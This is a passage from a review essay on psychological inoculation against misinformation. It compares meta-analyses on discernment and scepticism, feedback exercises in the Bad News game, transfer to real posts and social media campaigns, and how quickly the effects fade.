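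Other kinds of training can have the same side effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong because they were concerned that fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could make people doubt accurate information too. Stafford counts their study as independent confirmation of the case against inoculation, but it tested different interventions, so it supports a broader worry about warning people of falsehoods. According to *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), tips adapted from media literacy training help people tell AI-generated deepfakes from authentic images, but also make them more sceptical of the authentic ones.

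People in these tests usually aren't too trusting to begin with, so extra suspicion does more harm than it would if they were. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results, usually by a wide margin. In 203, they made slightly more errors on true news than on false news. Participants in misinformation studies therefore tend to be somewhat too sceptical and to have fairly good judgement already, which leaves training less room to improve it.

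### The reply, and a third analysis

Researchers behind the inoculation programme responded to the critics with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They applied signal detection theory, the method the critics had recommended, to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Contrary to both of the critics' conclusions, they found that games and videos improved discernment and that neither made people more inclined to call everything unreliable.

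Stafford, a psychologist who has followed the dispute, praises the new analysis for its open data and for having a plan set in advance. But he is wary because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group and could share a flaw that adding more of them would not remove. For example, if the misleading posts had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people might learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. Stafford does not claim to have found such a flaw, and argues only that 33 similar studies should not count as 33 times the evidence of one contrary study from elsewhere.

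Another large analysis, posted online in 2025, supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis of individual participants' answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. This method compares many kinds of training through the control groups they share. Media literacy training, inoculation and writing letters to elders all made people more likely to call information false without improving their discernment.

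Most of the sample has nothing to do with inoculation, although its total size looks similar to that of Simchon and colleagues' sample. The supplement lists only 729 people in the inoculation groups of the main analysis, and 2,711 in an extended version that drew on more data. The main analysis had 5,015 people in media literacy groups and 9,228 in control groups. To sort every answer into "true" or "false", the researchers treated the middle option on scales such as 1 to 7 as missing and excluded people with missing values. Overall, about 28% of the data dropped out. Some training may work by moving people from "not sure" to "probably false", and this analysis could miss that because it discards "not sure" answers.

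| Analysis | Data | Effect of inoculation on discernment | Effect of inoculation on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Eight game and five control data sets, from five papers | No significant gain over controls | Increased |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 inoculation experiments, 37,025 people | Improved | No increase |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30 experiments on many kinds of training, 30,530 people, of whom at most 2,711 had inoculation alone | No improvement | Increased |

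Simchon and colleagues have the most evidence on inoculation itself, and their result makes it hard to argue that inoculation only increases distrust. Many of the early *Bad News* tests included only two or three true posts, so they were poorly suited to measuring discernment. However, an independent group that wrote its own posts and included more true ones found no gain in discernment. Together, these results suggest that inoculation can improve discernment on the kinds of material its developers use, but nobody yet knows how much this depends on their choice of material.

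Pfänder and Altay are working on another analysis of individual answers. In their plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), they commit to calculating *d′* and *c* for every experiment. By June 2025 they had processed 13 experiments, none on an inoculation game, and concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions against misinformation improve discernment or only make people more sceptical.

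### Adding feedback after the game

Trainers can try to keep players from becoming too distrustful, whoever is right about the average effect. *Bad News* gives players no practice at recognising sound posts and doesn't tell them when they are being too suspicious. Leder and colleagues therefore added a short exercise at the end, in which players judged posts one at a time and learned after each whether they had been right. They tested it in six experiments.

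In the first, 191 people rated 12 posts, nine misleading and three true, and then played *Bad News*. They next rated 12 different posts. A random half got feedback on each answer, including whether the post was real or fake and which manipulation technique it used, and could also look up the techniques. The others rated the same posts without feedback, so both groups got the practice of an immediate post-test. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 posts again.

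Playing the game without feedback had little lasting effect. After a week, ratings of misleading posts had fallen by 0.14 standard deviations, and ratings of true posts had barely changed. Feedback lowered ratings of misleading posts by a further 0.56 and raised ratings of true posts by 1.03. People who received feedback also gave more similar answers, which suggests that the exercise helped most of them, not just a few quick learners.

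The feedback in this experiment praised people only for giving ratings near the ends of the scale, such as 1 or 2 for a misleading post, so it may have taught them to give more extreme ratings. The second experiment, with 312 people in the UK, tested different kinds of feedback separately. One group learned only whether each answer was right or wrong. Another also had to name the technique and could read about it again. A third saw the "ideal" answer, which was always 1 for misleading posts and 7 for true ones. A control group played the game without feedback.

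| Feedback given after *Bad News* | Extra change in ratings of misleading posts after a week (standard deviations) | Extra change in ratings of true posts after a week (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: right or wrong, technique, praise for extreme ratings | −0.56 | +1.03 |
| Experiment 2: right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Experiment 2: right or wrong, technique | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.41 |
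| Experiment 2: right or wrong, ideal rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |

Showing participants the ideal rating had the largest effects, but Leder and colleagues doubt its practical value because it rewards black-and-white thinking. By the end, almost half of that group's responses to misleading posts were the lowest possible rating. A reviewer who had learned to rate every report as either perfect or worthless would score well on such a test, even though they would do the job badly.

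More surprisingly, naming the technique added nothing to simple right-or-wrong feedback, although it is the step that most resembles inoculation. Ratings of misleading posts fell less when the feedback named the technique than when it did not. In a short quiz at the end, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they could identify techniques. One experiment with about 80 people per group cannot settle whether people must learn the name of a fault to get better at noticing it, but the result is a reason not to assume that they must.

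The other four experiments took place inside the public versions of the games. Players took the test before and after play, and the feedback exercise came just before the second test.

| Experiment | Game | Players | Test posts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Harmony Square* | 559 | Four true, four misleading | With and without feedback |
| 4 | *Bad News* | 2,558 (1,890 with complete answers) | Two true, six misleading | With and without feedback |
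| 5 | *Bad News* | 419 | Four true, four false | Feedback only |
| 6 | *Bad News* | 882 | Four true, four misleading | Feedback only |

In *Harmony Square*, players judged five headlines, two of which were sound. Players who called a sound headline misleading were told not to be overly sceptical, because "sometimes a headline is just a headline". In the *Bad News* version, players judged four headlines and were also asked which technique each one used.

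Without feedback, both games lowered trust in true posts as well as misleading ones. Discernment did not improve in *Harmony Square*, and the evidence for a gain in *Bad News* was weak at best. This result is notable because the team includes the games' developers and it matches what their critics had found. With feedback, discernment improved in all four experiments, mainly because players became better at recognising true posts. Leder and colleagues' main measure was the average rating of true posts minus the average rating of misleading ones. That difference can change when only response bias has changed, as Pfänder and Altay note in their plan, so it matters that signal detection measures confirmed the improvement.

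### How far the feedback results can be trusted

The first two experiments provide the strongest evidence, because they assigned people at random and tested them a week later. But the most encouraging results, the gains on true posts, are based on only three true posts in each test. Answers to those three were not very consistent with one another, so they are a poor measure of how people treat true news in general.

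The one-week test also repeated the posts from the first test. Participants had never received feedback on those posts, so they cannot simply have memorised the answers. But the posts in the feedback exercise came from the same earlier studies and had the same mix of nine misleading and three true. Participants may therefore have learned what this research group's misleading posts look like, which is a version of Stafford's worry.

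The third to sixth experiments ran inside the games. All but the fourth had better-balanced tests, but none assigned players at random. In the third, people who played before 25 November 2022 got no feedback and those who played later did. In the fourth, players got feedback for three weeks in April 2023 and none for the following four weeks. In both experiments, the two groups may have differed in who played or in what was in the news at the time. The fifth and sixth experiments had no comparison group. All four tested people minutes after the feedback, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

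A more important gap for anyone designing a new course is that everyone in these experiments played an inoculation game first. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the game added anything to the feedback exercise. A dozen practice items with honest corrections might have worked just as well alone. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* reports that feedback alone had no significant effect on discernment or suspicion, but its feedback group had only 57 people, so the result is very weak evidence either way.

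Even so, the feedback experiments offer the best available answer to blanket suspicion, and they are easy to imitate. After a lesson on invented sources, a trainer could ask reviewers to judge short passages, some with real citations and some with invented ones, and tell them after each answer whether they were right. The passages with real citations are essential because reviewers can only learn that they are too suspicious by wrongly rejecting a real citation.

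### Accuracy prompts and payment

Besides feedback, another possible addition is an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether something is accurate before believing or sharing it. It teaches no skill and takes a few seconds. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, which had 1,150 people in its accuracy prompt groups, found no significant effect on discernment or suspicion.

Accuracy prompts may help more when combined with a lesson. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), using true and false headlines that were either emotionally manipulative or neutral. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people notice the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Adding an accuracy prompt did help them tell the two apart, because they believed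 more of the true headlines.

This experiment also suggests one reason studies of inoculation disagree. Some test whether people can recognise manipulation techniques in posts, while others test whether they can recognise false posts. Because some manipulative headlines are true and some false ones are written in a neutral tone, a lesson about manipulation may improve the first skill without improving the second. If a test mixes the two, its results will depend on how often the manipulative items are also the false ones.

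Paying people for correct answers was the only intervention in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* that improved discernment without making people more suspicious. The 1,246 people in the paid groups received no lesson on what to look for, so they apparently already had some ability to tell true from false that they didn't use until they were offered money. Part of what looks like poor judgement in these tests may therefore be a lack of effort.

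## Does the training carry over to new material and real settings?

Training is of little use if it helps people only in the test that follows it. Using what one has learned on new material or in a new setting is called transfer, or cross-protection in the inoculation literature. It can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others:

- recognising new examples of a technique that the training taught
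- recognising misleading material that uses none of the taught techniques
- applying the lesson in other formats, languages and cultures
- behaving differently outside a study, for instance when deciding what to share.

The evidence is good for new examples and gets thinner further down the list.

### New examples of a taught technique

In their video experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues deliberately used test posts on topics that the videos had not covered, so viewers who did well had learned to recognise the technique, not just a particular claim. However, the researchers wrote those posts to contain clear examples of each technique, and real misinformation is less clear-cut.

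In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022), Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden used real posts instead. They asked 1,216 *Bad News* players to rate the reliability of nine tweets before and after the game. Six were real examples of the game's six techniques, such as "Exposing the shadow 'elite' controlling the world" for conspiracy. One was a false claim about the coronavirus, and two were true news items. The average rating of the seven misleading tweets fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on the seven-point scale (d = 0.37). The effect was larger in the first online survey, which used invented posts (d = 0.52).

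The effect therefore extends to real posts, but it is unclear whether the players' judgement improved. Ratings of the two true items also fell, from 5.35 to 5.18. The gap between true and misleading items grew by 0.18 points, which the researchers count as better discernment, but extra suspicion alone can widen the gap. The experiment also had no control group, and players rated the same nine tweets twice.

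### False headlines without the taught techniques

The second experiment in the same paper tested whether the game helps with misinformation it does not cover. The false headlines came from earlier research and did not explicitly use any of the six techniques. Each of the 968 players rated the accuracy of four false and four true headlines before the game, and four different ones of each kind afterwards. Two groups of players saw the two sets of headlines in opposite orders.

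| Order of the headlines | False, before | False, after | True, before | True, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 2.67 | 2.41 | 4.77 | 4.50 |
| Set B, then set A | 2.36 | 2.41 | 4.36 | 4.68 |
| Both groups together | 2.52 | 2.41 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

Overall, ratings of false headlines fell by 0.11 points (d = 0.10) and ratings of true ones did not change. But the two groups' ratings moved in different directions, because the headlines in set A, both true and false, seemed more believable from the start. People who went from A to B would probably have given lower ratings the second time even without playing the game.

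Comparing ratings of the same headlines avoids this problem. Players rated set A's false headlines 2.66 if they saw them before the game and 2.41 if they saw them afterwards. For set B, the ratings were 2.36 before and 2.40 afterwards. The whole benefit therefore comes from set A's four false headlines, and again there was no control group.

The effect was d = 0.37 for tweets that mostly used taught techniques and d = 0.10 for these headlines. The ratio, about a quarter, is not a reliable estimate of how much of the effect carries over, because one experiment asked about reliability and repeated its items, while the other asked about accuracy and used new ones.

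The headlines also don't show whether learning about one technique helps people spot another. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden leave open, for example, whether learning about conspiracy theories helps someone spot an impersonator. Until someone tests this, it is safer to assume that a course protects people mainly against the techniques it teaches.

### What breadth costs

Issue-based training should have a larger effect on its target than technique-based training. Someone who has read a rebuttal of a particular claim only has to recognise the claim and remember what was wrong with it, whereas someone who has learned about a technique must notice it in unfamiliar wording and then decide whether it makes the item unreliable. Training that covers many techniques also has less time for each, about two and a half minutes in *Bad News*. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social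 media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) point out that a single technique is easier to remember.

The evidence fits this reasoning but is mostly indirect. McGuire's students were well protected against objections they had seen refuted, but had hardly any protection against new ones presented immediately afterwards. A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, cited by Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, found an average effect of d = 0.43 for traditional inoculation, which dealt mainly with particular issues. That is a little above the 0.37 that Roozenbeek and colleagues found for real tweets, and well above their 0.10 for headlines without the taught techniques. But older studies usually measured whether people kept a belief after an attack, not how they rated a series of posts, so the size of the advantage can't be estimated from these numbers.

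A smaller effect can do more good if it applies more often. Suppose an issue-based lesson lowers trust in one false claim by 0.6 points, while a technique-based lesson lowers trust by 0.3 points in every post that uses the technique. If a person then sees the false claim once and the technique in eight other posts, the issue-based lesson removes 0.6 points of misplaced trust in total, and the technique-based lesson removes 2.4. Broader training is therefore worth the smaller effect when nobody can predict which claims people will see. When the same few errors recur, it makes more sense to teach those errors directly.

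### Other languages, cultures and formats

*Bad News* had already lowered trust in misleading posts in Germany, Greece and Poland, but those studies had no control groups. In *Enhancing Media Literacy in Higher Education*, Mateus, Etesse and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled trial in Peru, modelled on Basol and colleagues' comparison of the game with *Tetris*. They rewrote the game in neutral Latin American Spanish and removed country-specific political references. Students at two private universities in Lima rated six misleading and two true posts. At least a week later, they played *Bad News* or *Tetris* and gave ratings again.

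The main result is a successful replication. After play, the *Bad News* group rated misleading posts 0.52 points lower than the *Tetris* group (d of about 0.55). Oddly, ratings in the *Bad News* group barely moved, from 2.89 to 2.85, while those in the *Tetris* group rose from 2.97 to 3.37. Mateus and colleagues suggest that *Tetris* may have made students less vigilant, or that something about the session affected the ratings. If so, part of the gap reflects what happened to the control group.

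The *Bad News* group also trusted both true posts less than the *Tetris* group did. By the same calculation, the differences are about 0.38 and 0.61, roughly as large as the effect on misinformation. Two posts are too few to be sure, but the result looks more like general suspicion than better judgement.

Many students also dropped out, and the analysis included only 301 of the 512 who had taken part in at least one session. The *Bad News* group lost 47% of its students and the *Tetris* group 36%, so the groups may have become less similar than they were after random assignment.

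The result was more encouraging for *Gali Fakta*, a game written for Indonesian players. Facciani (2024) reports in *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information* that players became more sceptical of false headlines and less willing to share them, without becoming more sceptical of true ones. This does not show that the local design was responsible, because a translated game might have done equally well. Testing that requires comparing games, which Facciani's team has since done with *Gali Fakta* and *Harmony Square* in Indonesia and the United States (*Cross-cultural study compares Gali Fakta and Harmony Square media literacy interventions*). Mateus and colleagues cite a randomised trial among Latinos in the United States in which culturally tailored videos improved detection of manipulation and reduced sharing more than the originals did.

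Researchers know less about transfer between formats. Most tests use short written posts or headlines, whether the lesson was a game or a video. Mateus and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to manipulated images, video or audio. Reviewers of AI work often have to check long documents, which are even less like the test items.

### The YouTube and Instagram campaigns

Two field studies used advertisements to reach people who had not signed up for an experiment. In the first, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran their videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube advertisements in the United States. About 967,000 people watched one of them for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a single question that asked them to identify the technique in a headline from four options. One headline claimed that caffeine must either stop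 people sleeping for four hours or do nothing. A comparison group of similar users answered the questions without seeing a video.

Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues later described the gain as 5% to 10%, but the average in the original paper was about 5%. This average was slightly below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worth having. The gain also depended heavily on the headline: it was about 10 points for one about schools and street crime, and close to zero for one about an airline whose kindness "will make you tear up".

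The Instagram study found a much larger difference. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. The video used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its example. One to ten days later, they asked users in a poll whether another headline was an example of fearmongering (the correct answer) or a false dilemma.

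| | Saw the video | Did not see the video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first poll | 59.6% (of 403) | 38.2% (of 403) | 21.4 points |
| Correct five months later | 66.4% (of 244) | 44.0% (of 432) | 22.4 points |

The difference is too large to be chance, but the video may not have caused all of it. The researchers could not assign users at random, so they used people born in April, July or October as the comparison group. That would have been a reasonable substitute if they had polled everyone who was shown the video, but they polled only those who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of the people the campaign reached. The comparison group was not selected for interest in this way, so the study compares unusually attentive users with ordinary ones. The YouTube study has a similar weakness, because its viewers could have skipped the advertisement.

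Only about 1% of users answered the Instagram poll, and they may not be typical of the rest. The follow-up may also have reached different people, so it cannot show that individuals remembered the lesson for five months.

The poll question raises another doubt. It had two options, so people who guessed should have been right about half the time, yet only 38% of the comparison group were. Something about the headline, the wording or the layout probably drew people towards "false dilemma", and part of the video's effect may have been to make the other answer more familiar. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues take the 38% as a sign that young people are poor at recognising emotional manipulation, but that alone should have produced a score near 50%.

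Neither campaign included a neutral headline, so the results cannot show whether viewers would also see manipulation where there was none. Everyone who saw the emotional language video on YouTube got a question whose answer was "emotional language", so they could answer correctly by remembering the video's topic. The results do show that a short advertisement can help people name a technique when asked.

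### From naming a technique to acting differently

Neither campaign measured whether people believed the headlines, and naming a technique does not guarantee a better decision about the post. In controlled experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues measured both belief and technique recognition, and asked participants whether they would share each post. The table gives each video's effect (d) on how well people distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones on each question.

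| Video | Does the post use the technique? | Is it trustworthy? | Would you share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

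The effect on trust was usually about half the effect on recognition or less, and the effect on sharing was usually smaller still. This makes sense because a person can notice emotional language and still think a post is true, or distrust a post and share it as a joke. A course can therefore raise scores on a recognition test while changing few decisions. Judging whether something is true is a further step, and inoculation alone did not help people do it in the experiment by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues.

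Even asking people whether they would share a post directs their attention to that post. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) removed that cue by having participants scroll through an imitation social media feed, where they could like or share anything. Partway through, a randomly chosen half saw the emotional language video and the rest saw one on an unrelated topic, such as bananas or curling. Each of the four experiments had about 950 participants.

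| What the feed contained after the video | Effect on sharing emotional or manipulative posts |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | None found |
| Invented posts using five manipulation techniques, with neutral posts | None found |
| Invented posts in which emotional language was the only manipulation, with neutral posts | Less sharing (d = 0.16) |

The video changed sharing only when the feed resembled the usual test. In that feed, the effect was 0.16, close to the 0.21 in the original experiment, which suggests that scrolling itself did little to weaken it. When the feed also included other kinds of manipulation, the video had no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to apply the lesson unprompted.

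The experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence for this conclusion. Wang and colleagues selected those tweets for emotional language, which is often honest, so someone who understood the video might rightly have kept sharing them. The feed with five techniques is a better test because its emotional posts were manipulative. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they noticed the manipulation, so some may have spotted it and shared the posts anyway.

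Another simulation had a better result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in the UK. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labels marking them as false did. Wang and colleagues argue that some earlier simulations made the task easier by showing one post at a time, which made it obvious which post to judge.

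### Sharing on real social networks

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure what people actually post. They ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X), aimed at 967,640 accounts that followed people whose tweets had been flagged as misinformation. One group was assigned to see the emotional language video and the other a video about how children learn. The researchers then examined the emotions in users' tweets and the reliability of the news sites those tweets linked to.

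There was no meaningful change in either campaign. In the first, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites. In the second, the inoculation group did not post or retweet less anger or fear, and the few significant differences went in the wrong direction.

Hardly anyone in the inoculation group saw the video, so this result is not good evidence that the video has no effect. Because of Twitter's privacy rules, only about 30% of the advertisements' audience came from the researchers' list, and only about a quarter of the targeted users watched. At most 7.5% of the intended group saw the video, and the researchers could not tell which users had seen it. If those viewers had cut their links to unreliable sites by a fifth, the group's average would have fallen by only 1.5%.

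The study also gives a reason to be careful with positive results from the field. When the researchers compared periods ranging from an hour to several days around the start of the campaign, significant effects appeared in some, disappeared in others, and sometimes even reversed. A team that looked at only one period could easily have reported a success.

Other interventions have produced small changes in what people share on social media. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports randomised trials of accuracy reminders with 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. On Twitter, active users who had shared misinformation before became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content. In another study that Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues discuss, people who took a quiz on spotting fake accounts retweeted less of everything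 for a week, so they may have become more cautious without becoming more selective.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues suggest that it may be unrealistic to expect a short video to change what people share. Research they cite suggests that most people who share misinformation do so for political reasons or out of habit, and a video can help only those who share it by mistake. Those people must also watch the video and then come across misinformation before the effect wears off.

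Some of these obstacles matter less for reviewers, whose job is to look for faults and who usually don't want to pass on bad work. But the difficulty in Wang and colleagues' mixed feed could affect them too, because an AI-written report may contain several kinds of error, with nothing to indicate which to look for.

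## How quickly does the effect fade?

Most researchers have tested people within minutes of a lesson about misinformation, but people rarely encounter misinformation or an AI error that soon after learning about it. A few researchers have waited weeks or months, and their results depend heavily on how often they tested people in between.

### The first long follow-ups

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, followed *Bad News* players for up to three months, with *Tetris* players as the control group. Everyone rated 18 misleading posts and three true ones before and immediately after playing. Participants in the first experiment repeated the ratings after 1, 5 and 13 weeks, while those in the second did so once more, after 9 weeks.

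The table shows how much further the ratings of misleading posts had fallen among *Bad News* players than among *Tetris* players, in points on the seven-step scale.

| Time since the game | Experiment 1 (118 people, three follow-ups) | Experiment 2 (110 people, one follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1 week | 0.57 | |
| 5 weeks | 0.65 | |
| 9 weeks | | 0.15 |
| 13 weeks | 0.53 | |

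In the first experiment, the effect was as large after 13 weeks as on the first day. In the second, only about 36% of the initial effect remained after nine weeks, and what remained was not statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that the extra tests kept the lesson fresh. Players might instead have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so a third experiment used different misleading posts at the follow-up. The average rating was 2.83 right after the game and 2.79 at the follow-up, which is evidence against simple repetition. But the two sets of posts were not well matched. Ratings of the emotional posts rose by 0.74 points and ratings of the impersonation posts fell by 0.59, so the averages may be close partly by luck.

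Another weakness of the comparison between the first two experiments is that nobody randomly assigned people to take many tests or few. The second experiment also lost 43% of its participants, against 22% in the first, and nearly all of those whose age is known were under 25. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues have since studied the role of testing directly, in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*.

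Distrust of true posts faded too. In the second experiment, *Bad News* players' average rating of true posts fell from 4.62 to 4.23 right after the game, but was back to 4.60 nine weeks later. The researchers consider this measure unreliable because it used so few posts. If the pattern is real, forgetting removed an unwanted side effect of the game along with much of its benefit.

### Text, game and video without boosters

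Maertens and colleagues (2025) compared all three formats in five experiments with 11,759 participants in total. The results here come from the groups that had no booster session.

In the text experiment, people either read the inoculation message about climate scientists or did a word-sorting task. They saw a misleading petition the same day, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. On the first day, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5% among people who had sorted words. Among those who had read the message, the estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1%. Each person took the final test only once, so no one's result could benefit from an earlier follow-up.

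The game experiment measured how reliable people found misleading posts, with a separate group of *Bad News* players for each follow-up. The video experiment (Study 5) used a 30-second video on emotional language and measured how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones. Everyone took one test straight after the video and another 29 days later.

| Lesson | Effect straight afterwards (d) | Effect after 8 or 9 days (d) | Effect after 29 days (d) |
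|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate scientists | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | No test | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. For both the text and the game, the interval after about a week lies entirely below the first one, so the effect almost certainly shrank during that time. It is less clear whether it kept shrinking, because the text's intervals at 8 and 29 days overlap heavily.

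The game's effect after nine days just missed significance (p = .061), which does not mean it had disappeared. Maertens and colleagues had planned for 220 people per group but averaged 135, too few to measure a small effect well. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, gave only weak support for no effect at either follow-up.

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the formats, because each experiment measured something different. The text included a message about the scientific consensus, and the test was on that consensus, so people could do well by remembering one fact. The measure used for the game left out true posts, so part of the game's effect may be general suspicion.

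The text's effect may also have lasted longer because of its issue-based content rather than its format. Maertens and colleagues cite a study by Basol and colleagues in which a text and a game both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster than the game's.

### Does a video last two weeks or a month?

According to the paper's abstract, text and video inoculation can remain effective for a month. According to its discussion, however, the effects of games and videos "lost significance within the first two weeks without a booster intervention". The two-week claim was not a last-minute slip, since it also appears in the researchers' January 2024 reply to reviewers, printed in the *Peer Review File*.

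The difference probably comes from testing. In Study 5, everyone took an immediate test, and the effect lasted a month. Study 3 tested some viewers immediately and others only after two weeks. In the delayed group, which had no practice, the effect had faded by then. Maertens and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence that taking a test works as a booster.

Study 4 followed viewers at 4, 10 and 30 days, but the main article gives no effect sizes for it, so it is of little help in judging how quickly the effect fades. Orosz, Faragó and colleagues (2024), in *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, looked for scalable digital-skills training that still helped people recognise manipulative content after a month without boosters. They found one example, Study 5. The claim that a short video works for a month therefore rests mainly on Study 5, which included a practice test.

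One reviewer objected to calling even a month "long-term", because vaccines can protect people for years. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use the term for anything longer than a few seconds. They kept the term in the title but added a warning that psychological inoculation wears off faster than a medical vaccine.

### Working out the half-life

If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, it decays exponentially and has a fixed half-life, the time it takes to fall by half. Two measurements are enough to calculate it:

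half-life = days between the measurements × ln 2 ÷ ln(first effect ÷ later effect)

The text's effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in 8 days, a half-life of about 8.5 days. At that rate, it would have dropped to 0.07 by day 29, but it was 0.28, four times as large. Between day 8 and day 29, the half-life was about 47 days, so the effect seems to have faded quickly at first and then much more slowly. Memory researchers have long found the same pattern in forgetting.

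These three measurements are not precise enough to prove that the curve flattens, although flattening fits the estimates better than steady decay does. An effect that began at 0.74 and halved every 16 days would be 0.52 on day 8 and 0.21 on day 29, and both values lie within the confidence intervals.

The game's effect fell from 0.779 to 0.244 in 9 days, a half-life of about 5.4 days. This estimate is uncertain. If the first figure is held fixed, the upper end of the day 9 interval gives a half-life of 14 days, while the lower end would mean that the effect had already gone. Even with a half-life of 14 days, less than 5% of the effect should remain after nine weeks, yet 36% remained in the earlier *Bad News* experiment. Perhaps the game's effect also levels off, or the immediate test in that experiment helped preserve it. The remaining effect was also small enough to be due to chance.

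For the video, the same calculation gives about 81 days, but the interval at day 29 is consistent with anything from about 17 days to no fading.

The early loss matters most to anyone planning a course, because a test on the day of the lesson would have shown an effect about twice as large as the one a week or so later for the text, and about three times as large for the game.

### Forgetting, or losing interest?

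If resistance depends on threat, as inoculation theory holds, the effect might fade because people stop feeling threatened. Maertens and colleagues therefore measured motivation as well as memory, which they tested with multiple-choice questions about the lesson. Memory was the best predictor of how well people resisted misinformation, and motivation mattered less. This fits *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, which points out that inoculation fades over weeks, much as people forget rebuttals of false claims.

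The evidence for the link with memory is partly correlational, however. People who remember a lesson well may simply have paid more attention to it or be better at this kind of test.

McGuire suspected that people need time after a lesson to build their defences, in which case the effect should grow before it fades. Maertens and colleagues instead found that the effect faded fastest soon after the lesson. But their text and game experiments had no follow-up before day 8, so they could have missed a short rise in the first few days.

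Motivation may still help, because a lesson could last longer when people care about who might be misled than when they get only a general warning. Orosz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 801 young Hungarians. Some had done a ten-minute exercise that treated them as the digital experts in their families and drew on their wish to protect elderly relatives. Four weeks later, with no booster, they were better than the control group at telling false news from real news, and they had not become more sceptical of real news. However, the exercise was not a standard inoculation lesson, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

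### When the control group catches up

In the newest trials, the effect shrank for a different reason. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, an August 2026 brief from PERIL, an American research lab that studies extremism, reports two randomised studies of short prebunking videos. The first followed 2,394 adults. Some watched a video on Holocaust denial that explained "manufactured doubt", the use of misleading questions to undermine settled facts, while the control group watched nothing. Everyone then tried to recognise the technique in a post unrelated to antisemitism.

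| Time of test | Correct, watched a video | Correct, watched nothing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| About 2 weeks later | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| About 4½ weeks later | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

The gap fell by more than half, but viewers did not get worse. The control group improved by 20 points without any lesson, probably because the test itself taught people what to look for. (Weaker participants may also have dropped out.)

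The published percentages don't show how much the viewers forgot. If practice helped them as much as it helped the control group, they should have reached 92%, and their score of 75% would mean that forgetting lowered their score by 17 percentage points. But if viewers could learn from the test only what the video had already explained, they had little to gain from it and may have forgotten almost nothing.

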